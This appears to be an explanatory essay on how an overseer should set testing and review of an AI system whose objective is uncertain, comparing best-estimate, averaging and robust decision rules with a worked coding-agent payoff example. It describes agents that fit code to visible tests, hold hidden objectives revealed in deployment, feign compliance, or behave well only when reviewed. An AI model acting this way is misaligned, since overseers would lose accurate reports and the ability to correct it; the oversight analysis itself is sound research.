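# Best-estimate and robust oversight when an AI's objective is uncertain

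## The overseer's choice when an AI's objective is uncertain

The overseer of an AI system, such as its developer, a company that deploys it, or a regulator, has to decide how much freedom to give it without knowing for certain what its objective is. The overseer can act as if the most likely objective were the true one, or hedge by giving up some of the system's usefulness to protect against a wrong estimate. Economists have long studied similar choices in medicine and climate policy, and in the last two years some of them have turned to AI.

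An overseer can lose by trusting an AI or by refusing to use it. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) gives the example of a medical AI that decides which patients to treat. If the AI shares the hospital's aims, detailed patient records help it find the people a treatment would benefit, but an AI with contrary aims can use the same records to find the people the treatment would harm. The hospital can avoid this harm by not using the AI, but then it loses the benefit.

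### What counts as an objective

An AI system's *objective* is what its behaviour is effectively directed at, whether or not its developer intended it. Fudenberg and Liang use the term similarly. They call an AI misaligned if its "effective objective" differs from the designer's, even if the AI is not malicious, conscious or deceptive. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines an aligned system as one that pursues the objectives some party intends, and a misaligned system as one that pursues unintended ones.

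A coding agent (an AI that writes and runs software with little supervision) may make an ordinary mistake, such as a bug, because the problem is hard, and better information about the problem will usually help. But if the agent has the wrong objective, better information may only make it more effective at pursuing that objective.

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes two classic philosophical positions on what it means to have a goal. Daniel Dennett holds that a system has goals if attributing goals to it lets an observer predict its actions reliably. Jerry Fodor holds that goals are real internal representations that cause the actions, so two systems could behave identically and still have different goals. The definition used here follows Dennett's, but "behaviour" has to include what the system would do in situations it has not met yet. Otherwise, an objective that affects behaviour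 only after deployment would not count as different until the damage had begun.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) takes a more sceptical position, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively because any such measurement shows only how well some formal model fits the system. An overseer can accept most of this. To choose a policy, the overseer needs to predict how the agent will act under light or heavy supervision, and "its objective is X" can be shorthand for one set of predictions. The objection is a problem for the overseer if no single set of predictions holds across settings. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, thinks this is fairly likely for some future systems, which might act on consistent goals in familiar situations but unpredictably, though still competently, in strange ones.

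### Why training does not settle the objective

Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting a neural network until its outputs score well on some measure, rather than by writing in an objective directly. Many different objectives could produce the same high scores.

Kokotajlo illustrates this with a tiny network that researchers trained to find cheese in virtual mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right area, so the network's behavior fitted at least three goals: "get the cheese", "go to the top-right corner, and once there get the cheese", and "get the cheese if it is in the corner and otherwise avoid it". When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it and headed for the corner. The training scores could not distinguish between these goals, so the outcome depended on some tendency of the network to learn one idea more easily than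 another. Kokotajlo describes predicting such tendencies as closer to an art than a science.

This failure is called goal misgeneralization. The system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stressed that it can happen even when the developer's specification is correct, so a more careful specification is not enough to prevent it.

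The specification is often faulty too. A software company wants programs that work, but an automated training process can score only what it can check, such as whether tests pass. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists fitting code to the visible tests among the shortcuts that coding agents take. In one case, an agent working on date calculations built its program's logic around the configuration used in the tests, so the program might fail on cases the tests did not cover.

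Worse, good conduct may be a means to something else. As *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out, a system with a misaligned internal objective may look competent and compliant because looking that way is useful to it, which makes success on the job a weaker sign of alignment as systems improve. (How often real models end up like this is an empirical matter; Uuk and colleagues, reviewing 19 studies of models up to mid-2025, found the evidence for loss of control supportive but weak.)

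An overseer can try to infer an AI's objective from its behaviour, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. The inference is ambiguous because several objectives can explain the same behaviour. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) criticises existing methods for returning a single overconfident answer or leaving the ambiguity unaddressed. It proposes a method that returns a probability distribution over objectives, which narrows as evidence comes in.

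Expert estimates of an AI's objective also vary widely. Kokotajlo asked how likely various objectives were to feature prominently in a hypothetical advanced AI. One was "getting reinforced", which roughly means a drive to score well in training. Three forecasters gave it probabilities of 50%, 5% and 20%.

### What the overseer can vary

An *oversight policy* is the overseer's choice of how much to test, review and restrict an AI system. The overseer can test the system before giving it real work, or on staged work alongside real work. In a review, a person or another program examines the system's actions before or after they take effect. Restrictions limit which files and networks the system may use and which kinds of task it may do.

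Some restrictions work even if the overseer cannot follow the system's reasoning. Fudenberg and Liang study two such restrictions, which are a limit on the information the AI receives and a fixed rate at which it may take the risky action. An overseer can count treatments or code changes without judging whether each one was wise.

Such measures have value apart from any attempt to repair the objective. Uuk and colleagues note that a system with the wrong objective might remain under control if the safeguards are good enough. But safeguards require human attention, which is limited. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) gives the example of a code reviewer who keeps rechecking a reliable module and so has less time for a fragile one.

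Companies already make this choice. When users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve each action by hand, the agent must wait for a person at every step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, for most individual and team subscribers, an automated check now allows safe actions and blocks risky ones by default. Anthropic said the change lets the agent work autonomously for longer and that, in its own testing, the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did.

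Here, the overseer is uncertain about the AI's objective. A large related literature studies cases where the AI is uncertain about the human's. In an *assistance game*, as *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes it, a human and an AI share one reward function, but the AI starts out unsure what it is. The AI in that study helps a person build a structure in Minecraft without having seen the plan. This assumes that the AI is already trying to help. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) questions that assumption and examines when a person who is unsure how well alignment has worked should delegate to the AI at all. *The Oversight Game* (2025) similarly distinguishes inferring what the human wants from deciding when to use scarce human oversight.

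### A coding agent with three possible objectives

For example, a software company about to deploy a coding agent might have three oversight policies to choose from. Under light checks, the agent's work goes live if it passes automated tests. Under sampled review, engineers also read a random share of the changes. Under full review, an engineer reads and approves every change before it takes effect.

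The agent might have any of three objectives. The *intended* objective is to write software that does what the company needs. The *score-seeking* objective is to pass the checks, cutting corners where that is easier. The *hidden* objective conflicts with the developer's aims and becomes apparent only in deployment.

| Oversight policy | Intended | Score-seeking | Hidden |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Light checks | 100 | 20 | −1000 |
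| Sampled review | 80 | 60 | −50 |
| Full review | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| *Overseer's probability* | *92%* | *8%* | *not on the list* |

Each number is a *payoff*, the value to the overseer of using that policy if the agent has that objective, after subtracting the time and delay that review adds. The units are arbitrary but must be the same throughout, so that a slow release can be compared with a serious breach. If the agent has the intended objective, sampled review lowers the payoff by 20 points through engineers' time and delay, and full review lowers it by 80. If the agent is score-seeking, sampled review catches enough shoddy work to make up for the time and delay. If the agent has the hidden objective, light checks let through a disaster, sampled review lets through some harm, and full review leaves the company slightly better off than it would be without the agent.

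The payoffs in the bottom row are based on reviewers who stay alert. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard program that sends a human five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, and argues that the second can be less safe because a tired reviewer approves actions without checking them carefully. A company whose engineers tire quickly should put a number lower than 10, perhaps much lower, in the last cell.

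A policy is dominated if another policy does at least as well under every objective and better under at least one. Nobody should choose a dominated policy. None of the three policies here is dominated, since each is the best available under one objective. But sampled review beats full review under both objectives outside the hidden column, so the case for full review depends entirely on a column that this overseer does not have.

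### Probabilities, estimates and regret

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives a compact version of the standard notation from decision theory. The decision maker has a set of possible actions *C*, a list *S* of possible "states of nature", and a function *w*(*c*, *s*) for the value of action *c* in state *s*. Here the actions are oversight policies, the states are the agent's possible objectives, and *w* is the payoff in the table. The overseer wants to maximise *w*(*c*, *s*\*), where *s*\* is the agent's true objective, but does not know *s*\*.

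A *probability over objectives* divides the overseer's belief among the objectives on a list, in shares that add up to 100%. This overseer has put 92% on the intended objective and 8% on score-seeking, which leaves nothing for any other objective. The hidden objective is an *unrecognised objective*, one that the AI might have but that gets no probability because it is missing from the overseer's list. The overseer never thought of it, which is different from considering it and judging it impossible.

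Manski describes the list of states in ordinary decision theory as one of "known unknowns" and says the theory does not attempt the far harder problem of possibilities nobody has conceived. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which applies the same framework to AI far beyond human ability, also leaves these possibilities out. One can add a catch-all entry, as Kokotajlo did with "other goals", and the three forecasters gave that entry 50%, 90% and 50%. The forecasters were candid, but their figures are hard to use because an overseer still has no payoffs to enter for "other goals".

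A *point estimate* is the single objective the overseer treats as the best guess. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) defines it formally as a function from the data to one state of nature. If the unknown were a quantity, such as the effect of a drug, the estimate might be an average. The intended and score-seeking objectives can't be averaged, so the natural estimate is the more probable one, which in the example is the intended objective.

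*Regret* is the payoff lost by not having chosen the policy that was best for the true objective:

regret(*c*, *s*) = [largest *w*(*d*, *s*) over all policies *d*] − *w*(*c*, *s*)

If the agent is score-seeking, the best policy has a payoff of 60 and light checks have a payoff of 20, so the regret of light checks under that objective is 40. Regret measures how much payoff the overseer loses by not knowing the objective. It can be small even when the payoff is very low, as long as every other policy would have done about as badly.

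The overseer still needs a rule for choosing a policy from the table. The *best-estimate rule* is to choose the policy that would be best if the point estimate were true. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* calls this as-if optimization, and other writers call it certainty equivalence or plug-in. The *averaging rule*, the ordinary Bayesian one, is to choose the policy with the highest probability-weighted average payoff across all recognised objectives.

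Two other rules use probabilities less, or not at all. Under the *worst-case rule* (maximin), the overseer chooses the policy whose lowest payoff is highest. Under the *regret rule* (minimax regret), the overseer chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. People confuse these rules, and Manski warns that they agree only in special cases.

Other rules fall between those pairs, for an overseer who has probabilities but only partly believes them. Under the *distributionally robust rule*, the overseer chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected payoff across all probability distributions within a fixed distance of the overseer's own. Under the *Bayes-robust rule*, the overseer uses probabilities for what evidence can settle and guards against the worst case, or a set of priors (starting probabilities), for what evidence cannot settle. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019)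 describes a closely related rule for a planner who can give only lower and upper probabilities for each state. The planner chooses the action with the highest minimum average welfare.

### What the example leaves out

The company in the example chooses a policy once, but a real overseer would learn from the agent's work and might tighten or loosen the policy after a month. An engineer who reads a sample of changes catches faults and also gathers evidence about the objective, a benefit the table does not include. Decision theory can account for this learning. In the framework that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1950, the decision-maker chooses a plan that maps whatever data may arrive to an action, such as "sample for a month, then relax if nothing turns up". Learning helps less if the possible objectives produce the same data until deployment, or if the company cannot undo the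 first bad outcome.

The table also assumes that the agent's objective does not react to the policy. An agent that can tell when engineers are reading its work could behave well in the sample and badly outside it. The −50 for sampled review would then depend on how well the agent tells the two apart, and the overseer would be playing a game against the agent. Fudenberg and Liang model part of this interaction by having the designer commit to limits before the AI chooses its actions within them. In the coding example, the payoffs stay fixed whatever the agent infers about who is watching.

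## Acting on the best estimate

Under the best-estimate rule, the company with the coding agent considers only the payoffs for the objective it thinks is most likely. Here that is the intended objective, so the company chooses light checks.

### The case for a single estimate

The rule is simple to apply. The company needs only three of the nine payoffs in its table, and these are the easiest to measure because they describe an agent that behaves as intended. It does not have to decide whether a disaster under the hidden objective would lose 1,000 points or 10,000. The company can also split the work between a team that tests the agent and reports its most probable objective and a team that sets the policy. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* observes that research and decision making are often separate in this way, since planners usually see only the researchers' conclusions,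 not the data behind them.

An overseer who acts on one estimate can still base it on every test, every log and prior knowledge, and can update it when new evidence arrives. An overseer who instead guards against the worst case on a fixed list of objectives would choose the same policy before and after a thousand clean tests, unless the tests ruled out an objective completely.

The rule also loses no usefulness if the estimate is right. The *hedging premium* is the payoff an overseer gives up by hedging when the estimate is right. In the example it is 20 points for sampled review and 80 for full review. Suppose the company deploys a hundred such agents, of which 92 have the intended objective and eight are score-seeking. Moving them all from light checks to sampled review would lose 20 points on each of the 92, or 1,840, and gain 40 points on each of the eight, or 320. The averaging rule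 therefore also favours light checks, by 93.6 points to 78.4 per agent.

Hedging also requires an overseer to guess which objectives to guard against, how bad they would be, and how much usefulness to give up for the protection. If the evidence about the most likely objective is good and the evidence for these other guesses is poor, it's reasonable to act on the good evidence.

### The mean and the most likely value

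"Acting on the best estimate" can mean acting on the mean or on the most likely value. The two are easy to confuse because they are equal for a symmetric bell curve. Distinct objectives have no mean, so the overseer acts on the most likely one, whether its probability is 92% or 51%.

The amount of review an agent needs can be averaged over the agent's possible objectives. Suppose engineers should read 10% of the changes if the agent has the intended objective and 60% if it is score-seeking. If the probabilities of these objectives are 92% and 8%, the mean is 14% and the most likely value is 10%.

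Which of these estimates is better depends on the loss from each error. *Econometrics For Decision Making* notes that the mean is the best prediction if the loss is the square of the error, and the median is best if the loss is the size of the error. The most likely value is best if every wrong guess has the same loss. The coding example doesn't meet that last condition, because treating a score-seeking agent as though it had the intended objective loses 40 points, while the opposite mistake loses 20.

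The mean can also mislead. The course notes *Certainty equivalence* give an example in which the unknown quantity is −1 with probability, say, 99% and 99 with probability 1%, so its mean is 0, a value it never takes. The decision maker must choose −1 or +1, and the loss is the distance from the true value. The two actions would be equally good if the quantity were 0, so someone acting on the mean might pick +1, which has an expected loss of 2.96. Picking −1 has an expected loss of 1.

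### Why squared losses make the rule exact

Under one kind of loss, an overseer who acts on the mean gives up nothing at all. Let *t* be the review level that an agent needs and *x* the level that the overseer chooses, both in hours a week, and let the loss be (*x* − *t*)². The overseer does not know *t* but believes that it has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The error *x* − *t* is the sum of *x* − μ, which the overseer controls, and μ − *t*, which averages zero. Squaring the sum and taking the average gives

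expected loss = (*x* − μ)² + σ²

The cross term drops out because μ − *t* averages zero. The overseer's choice affects only the first term, which is smallest when *x* = μ. If the mean is 5 hours and the standard deviation is 2, the expected loss is 4 at five hours of review, 5 at six hours and 8 at seven. Greater uncertainty raises all of these losses by the same amount, so it doesn't change the best choice. With a standard deviation of 20, each loss would be 396 higher, and five hours would still be best.

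Economists worked out this result in the 1950s for planners who act repeatedly. *Certainty equivalence* credits the name to Herbert Simon in 1956 and a similar result to Henri Theil in 1954. In *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, Theil (1957) considered a planner who chooses a whole strategy, in which later actions depend on information that has yet to arrive. Under certain conditions, the planner's best first action is the one that would be best if every uncertain quantity equalled its mean. This was very convenient in practice because the planner can first solve the problem as if the future were known and then substitute forecasts for the unknown values, as Hansen and Sargent describe in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*.

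A squared loss does not by itself justify acting on the best estimate if the overseer is also unsure how strongly the policy works. Suppose a company wants an automatic monitor to flag ten actions a day for human review, because fewer would let faults through and more would tire the reviewers. Each notch on the monitor's sensitivity setting adds two flagged actions a day on average, but the true figure is uncertain, with a standard deviation of one. If the company acted on the mean, it would choose five notches. At *n* notches the expected squared error is (2*n* − 10)² + *n*², which is 25 at five notches and 20 at four. The company does better to aim below its target, because each extra notch adds uncertainty about how many actions will be flagged.

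### Estimating a system and then controlling it

Engineers face a harder version of the problem when they have to learn how a machine responds before they can control it. In *linear-quadratic control*, the machine's state at the next moment is a linear function of its current state and the control applied, plus random noise:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *A* *x*ₜ + *B* *u*ₜ + *w*ₜ

Here *x* is the state, *u* is the control and *w* is the noise, and the cost is quadratic in *x* and *u*. If the engineer knows *A* and *B*, the noise does not affect the best way to respond to the state. Acting on estimates of *A* and *B* is not exactly optimal, however, and for years most researchers built protection against estimation error into their controllers.

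*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) showed that designing a controller as if the estimates were true often works better than designing a robust one. The paper compared the best-estimate controller's cost on the real system with the lowest possible cost. Once the estimation error ε is small enough, the excess cost is at most a constant times ε². For an earlier robust controller, the corresponding bound was a constant times ε. Estimation error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so a hundred times more data cuts the error to a tenth. That cuts the best-estimate controller's bound to a hundredth and the robust controller's bound to a tenth.

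The square appears because costs are flat near an optimum. A small error in the estimates produces a proportionally small error in the controller, and the excess cost grows with the square of the controller's deviation from the best one.

Mania and colleagues stress, however, that guaranteeing stability requires a much smaller error with the best-estimate controller than with the robust one. They conclude that protection against model error is important when uncertainty is moderate. They also explain why one earlier robust design performed well with accurate estimates. It guarded only against instability, and when the error was small this safeguard had no effect, so the design was effectively the best-estimate controller.

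Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, narrowed the gap between the two approaches by proving that a robust controller's excess cost can also shrink in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of experiments, though with a larger constant in the bound. They conjecture that the larger constant is unavoidable but have not proved it. Their robust controller minimises the largest regret over a region that probably contains the true system, so it follows a regret rule. A controller that averages over plausible systems matched the best-estimate controller's rate. In 500 runs of a simulated system with three state variables, the robust and averaging controllers both achieved stability with fewer experiments than the best-estimate controller.

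Their simplest example shows how a small estimation error can leave a system unstable. The system multiplies its state by 1.05 at each step, so it drifts away from zero unless the controller corrects it. An engineer who estimates the multiplier at 1.01, about 4% too low, and penalises control effort heavily would choose a small correction of 0.0424. The true multiplier after correction is then 1.05 − 0.0424 = 1.0076, which is still above one, so deviations keep growing and the long-run penalty is infinite. The robust design allows for higher values of the multiplier, so it applies a stronger correction and stabilises the system.

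These results support using the best-estimate rule to oversee AI when errors come in degrees. An overseer who slightly misjudges how often an agent cuts corners will choose slightly the wrong amount of review and lose very little. This support doesn't extend to mistaking a hidden objective for the intended one, because that error has no small version.

### Bounds when the true state is out of sight

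An AI's objective resembles what control theorists call a partially observed state, which the decision maker must infer from indirect signs. Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, studied best-estimate policies for such problems without requiring linear dynamics or quadratic costs. The decision maker works out the best action for each possible state, estimates the current state and takes the best action for that estimate. The estimate can be the mean, the most likely value or the output of any other estimator. If costs and dynamics change smoothly between nearby states, the resulting loss is bounded by an amount that grows with the expected distance between the estimate and the true state.

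The argument for a single decision has three steps. Let η be the expected distance between the true state and the estimate, and suppose that the loss from any action differs by at most *Ld* between two states a distance *d* apart.

1. The action that is best for the estimated state costs at most *L*η more on average, in the true state, than it would if the estimate were right.
2. If the estimate were right, no other action would cost less.
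3. The action that is best on average under the decision maker's actual uncertainty would cost at most *L*η more if the estimate were right than it does on average in the true state.

Together, these steps show that the best-estimate action is within 2*L*η of the best available. When there are many periods, Bozkurt and colleagues add up similar terms for each one, because an error now can also lead to a worse state later.

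The single-decision bound applies to the coding agent with *L* = 1 if the distance between two objectives is defined as the largest difference in any policy's payoff under them. The intended and score-seeking objectives are 80 points apart, because light checks are worth 100 under one and 20 under the other. With an 8% chance that the estimate is wrong, η is 6.4, so light checks are at most 12.8 points worse than the best policy on average. The bound is loose here, because light checks are in fact the best policy. The hidden objective is 1,100 points from the intended one, and each percentage point of probability moved to it from the intended objective would add 22 points to the bound. An overseer who left the hidden objective off the list would still calculate 12.8 and believe that light checks were safe.

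Bozkurt and colleagues also identify a type of problem for which best-estimate policies are unsuitable. Sometimes a decision maker can pay to learn the true state before acting. Someone who treats the estimate as certain will never pay, since there seems to be nothing left to learn. In the coding example, a test that perfectly distinguished the two listed objectives would let the company use light checks on intended agents and sampled review on score-seeking ones, for an average payoff of 96.8 instead of 93.6. The test is worth up to 3.2 points, but an overseer who strictly follows the best-estimate rule values it at zero. (How often real audits succeed in revealing an objective is a separate, empirical matter.)

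In practice, engineers add some experimentation to the rule. Mania and colleagues considered a controller that keeps updating its estimates while it runs and adds small random variations to its actions to learn more. Its total excess cost over *T* steps grows roughly as the square root of *T*, which is close to the best possible rate. An overseer could similarly use light checks by default and read a few randomly chosen changes solely to gain information.

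### Trusting calibrated forecasts

A more recent argument for acting on estimates concerns probability forecasts. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. If a forecaster is fully calibrated, no rule for choosing actions from the forecasts does better on average than treating them as correct. In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2026) asked how far this result holds when calibration is incomplete and the decision maker is cautious.

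In this setting, the decision maker takes the probabilities as correct and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. For a forecast over objectives, this is the averaging rule, and it can select a different action than acting on the most likely objective would. If a calibrated forecaster gives an agent a 60% chance of having the intended objective and a 40% chance of being score-seeking, the expected payoff is 68 for light checks and 72 for sampled review, but light checks are still the best action for the most likely objective. With the payoffs in the example, light checks are better on average only if the probability of the intended objective is above two-thirds.

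Full calibration is hard to achieve with many possible outcomes because the data it requires grows exponentially with their number. Kiyani and colleagues show that a much weaker property, *decision calibration*, is enough. It requires the forecasts to be right on average within each group of cases that lead to the same action. The company would need the average forecast for agents that get light checks to match the share of those agents that have the intended objective, and likewise for agents that get sampled review.

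Suppose the company gives light checks to two equally large groups of agents, with forecasts of 70% and 90%. Decision calibration guarantees only that 80% of the agents overall have the intended objective. The true shares might be 70% and 90%, or 60% and 100%. Light checks have an average payoff of 84 in every case that fits the guarantee, because the payoff depends only on the overall share. No other policy can guarantee a higher average, because the forecasts might be exactly right, in which case light checks are best for both groups. So even a decision maker who prepares for the worst case consistent with the guarantee should trust the forecasts.

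With weaker guarantees, the cautious decision maker should adjust the forecasts before acting on them, which does not always mean more review. If the company knows only that its forecasts are right on average across all agents, and that average is 80%, the best cautious policy is to ignore the individual forecasts and act on 80% for everyone. Even an agent with a forecast of 30% would get light checks, because the company has no guarantee that a low forecast is informative. If the forecasts are right on average within separate ranges, the company should act on the average for each range.

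Kiyani and colleagues measured the loss from this kind of caution on two datasets. In one, a neural network forecast daily demand for rental bikes, and the decision maker chose among three staffing levels. Training gave the network an incomplete form of calibration.

| Dataset and conditions | Trusting the forecasts | Cautious rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bike rentals, ordinary data | 0.474 | 0.463 |
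| Bike rentals, worst case for trusting | 0.393 | 0.412 |
| California housing, ordinary data | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| California housing, worst case for trusting | 0.155 | 0.166 |

On the bike data, caution lowered the average payoff by about 2% in ordinary conditions and raised it by about 5% in the worst case. On the housing data, where the decision was how much to invest, the loss was about 4% and the worst-case gain about 7%. The stakes in both tasks were mild, with no outcome close to the −1,000 in the coding example.

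This would be harder to apply to AI oversight. A forecaster becomes calibrated by making many forecasts and learning how they turned out. A bike company can do this because it learns the true demand every evening, but an AI developer may never learn an agent's true objective. If an agent with a hidden objective passes every check, the developer will probably record it as a success. Forecasts based on those records could then look well calibrated while being wrong about such agents.

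### When one kind of mistake costs more

The result for squared losses depends on treating an hour too much review as equally bad as an hour too little. In oversight, the two errors are rarely equally bad. Suppose again that the needed review level *t* has a mean of 5 hours and a standard deviation of 2, and that it follows a normal distribution (the bell curve). Each hour of missing review now adds 9 to the loss, because faults get through, and each hour of unnecessary review adds 1.

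An overseer can find the best level by considering a small increase in review. The increase saves 9 per hour if the current level is too low and wastes 1 per hour if it is already enough. The increase is worthwhile as long as nine times the probability of having too little exceeds the probability of having enough. These are equal when the probability of having enough is 90%, so the best level is the 90th percentile of *t*. For this distribution, that is 5 + 1.28 × 2, or about 7.56 hours.

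| Review level | Chance of too little | Expected cost of too little | Expected cost of too much | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 hours (the mean) | 50% | 7.18 | 0.80 | 7.98 |
| 7.56 hours (90th percentile) | 10% | 0.85 | 2.66 | 3.51 |

Five hours is the mean, the median and the most likely value of *t*, so every version of the best-estimate rule leads to the same choice. The expected loss of that choice is more than twice the minimum. The estimate is accurate, but the loss is high because the overseer ignores the spread around it, something that was harmless with a squared loss.

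More data reduces both expected losses but leaves their ratio unchanged, because both are proportional to the standard deviation. If further testing cut the standard deviation from 2 hours to 0.2, the losses would fall to 0.80 and 0.35. The best-estimate overseer would still lose about 2.3 times as much as necessary, though the difference might then be too small to matter. If the two errors were equally bad per hour, the best level would be the median, and acting on the estimate would again be right.

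The overseer could repair the rule by asking the testing team for the 90th percentile instead of the mean and acting on that figure as if it were certain. This keeps the simplicity of a single number. Hansen and Sargent describe a comparable repair for problems with linear dynamics and quadratic objectives, in which a decision maker who fears that the model is wrong can change only the forecasts and leave the optimisation step alone. But the testing team then needs to know what the overseer stands to lose, so the two teams can no longer work separately. The repair also works only for quantities such as hours of review, because a list of distinct objectives has no 90th percentile.

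### Why large-sample arguments are not enough

Researchers often justify acting on an estimate by showing that the estimate converges on the truth as data grow without limit. The economist Charles Manski objects that this doesn't show how well the resulting decisions turn out with the data available. In *Econometrics For Decision Making*, he argues for judging as-if optimization, which treats the estimate as if it were the truth, by its average performance at the real sample size in every state of the world that the decision maker considers possible. He traces the doubt to the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo, who warned in 1944 that first estimating and then predicting "may not be very efficient".

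Control theorists have come to a similar view. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Control*, point out that all real data is finite, so large-sample bounds are rules of thumb, though often accurate ones. An engineer needs finite-sample methods to work out how many samples it takes before a best-estimate controller will keep a system stable.

Manski objects to the argument but doesn't claim that the rule always performs badly. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* reports a case where it does well. A doctor must choose between two treatments after a randomised trial with 145 patients in each group. A best-estimate rule picks whichever treatment had the higher success rate in the trial. The conventional practice is to adopt the new treatment only if a statistical test rejects the idea that it is no better than the old one. The largest regret,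 measured as a loss in the probability of successful treatment, was 0.01 for the best-estimate rule and 0.05 for the conventional test. The best-estimate rule's regret is largest when the treatments' success rates differ by about three percentage points. It then picks the wrong treatment around 35% of the time, but the difference is small enough that these errors do little harm.

In other problems, a small sample calls for some hedging. Suppose engineers read 100 of an agent's changes, chosen at random, and find no faults. The best estimate of the fault rate, taken directly from the sample, is zero. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* gives a formula, from work by Hodges and Lehmann in 1950, for the prediction with the smallest maximum regret under squared loss:

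prediction = (*m*√*N* + ½) / (√*N* + 1)

Here *m* is the rate in the sample and *N* is the sample size. With no faults in 100 changes, the prediction is 0.5/11, or about 4.5%. With no faults in 10,000 changes, it is about 0.5%. The formula pulls the estimate towards one half, but the pull weakens as the sample grows, so with enough data it hardly matters which prediction the engineers use.

All of this assumes that the sample comes from the same population as the cases the decision will affect. Manski shows that otherwise the largest regret may never fall to zero, however much data arrives. In medicine, this can happen when doctors rely on records of past patients instead of a randomised trial, because the patients who received a treatment may have differed from those who did not. For AI, it can happen when an agent behaves differently when tested. If an agent with the hidden objective passes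 every test, more testing will only make the company more confident that the agent has the intended objective, and the regret from light checks on that agent will stay at 1,010 points.

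## Averaging over objectives and allowing for wrong probabilities

Under the averaging rule, the overseer uses every column of the payoff table that has a probability and scores each policy by its expected payoff:

*V*(*c*) = Σ *p*(*s*) *w*(*c*, *s*)

Here *p*(*s*) is the probability of objective *s*, and the sum runs over the objectives on the list. In the coding example, the scores are 93.6 for light checks, 78.4 for sampled review and 20 for full review, so this rule makes the same choice as the best-estimate rule. The loss of 1,000 under the hidden objective does not affect the scores because that objective has probability zero.

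The two rules can disagree once the hidden objective has some probability. If that probability were 2%, and the other two objectives shared the remaining 98% in the same proportions as before, light checks would score 71.7 and sampled review 75.8. The averaging overseer would switch to sampled review, while the best-estimate overseer would stay with light checks because the intended objective would still be the most likely one.

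### The case for averaging

One argument for the averaging rule starts from conditions on consistent choice. Hansen and Sargent's *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* sets out the standard version. Suppose an overseer can rank all policies, including lotteries between them. *Monotonicity* requires the overseer to prefer a policy that is at least as good under every objective. *Independence* requires that if the overseer prefers policy *f* to *g*, mixing both with the same third policy in the same proportions does not reverse the preference. Together with some technical conditions, these imply that the overseer chooses as if maximising an average payoff under some set of probabilities, but they do not determine what those probabilities should be.

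Another argument comes from Abraham Wald, who studied which decision rules are undominated. For a finite list of objectives, the reasoning is geometric.

1. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its payoffs under the objectives. The overseer can also choose between policies at random, so the available points include all the mixtures. A coin toss between light checks and full review, for example, has expected payoffs of 60, 20 and −495. The points therefore form a convex set, with no dents or holes.
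2. An undominated policy lies on the upper edge of this set, because otherwise some other policy would do at least as well everywhere and better somewhere.
3. A flat surface can touch a convex set at any point on its edge, with the whole set on one side. At an undominated point, the surface can be chosen so that its slope gives a weight of zero or more to every objective.
4. Scaled to add up to one, these weights are probabilities, and the policy has the highest average payoff under them.

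So even a very cautious overseer who chooses an undominated policy acts as if some set of probabilities were true. In the coding example, full review is best on average only if the hidden objective has a probability of at least 40%, however the overseer divides the remaining probability. A company that insists on full review can ask whether it believes the probability is anywhere near that high.

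The result is weaker for infinite lists. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, review the conditions that later work needed. When the unknown is a quantity that can take any value, there may be no probability distribution under which an undominated rule is best, though under some regularity conditions the rule is a limit of rules that are each best under some distribution. For example, the sample mean is undominated as an estimate of the centre of a bell curve under squared loss, but it is only the limit of Bayesian estimates whose priors become increasingly spread out.

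An overseer who averages with a positive probability on every objective will never choose a dominated policy. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) point out in *Bayes with No Shame* that this guarantee fails if some probabilities are zero. Suppose the company could add a free off switch to light checks, which would change the payoff under the hidden objective from −1,000 to −100 and leave the other payoffs unchanged. Light checks with the switch dominate light checks without it. But an averaging overseer who gives the hidden objective zero probability scores both at 93.6, and so has no reason to install the switch.

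Polson and Zantedeschi also give a case in which averaging beats a best estimate for every true fault rate strictly between 0 and 1. A forecaster sees *n* changes, of which *S* have faults, and gives a probability that the next one will have a fault. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happens. The best estimate from the data is *S*/*n*, so after 100 changes without a fault the forecast is zero, and the penalty is infinite if the next change has one. Averaging over possible fault rates with a standard prior gives (*S* + ½)/(*n* + 1), which is about 0.5% in this example. At every fault rate in that range, the expected penalty is finite with averaging but infinite with the best estimate.

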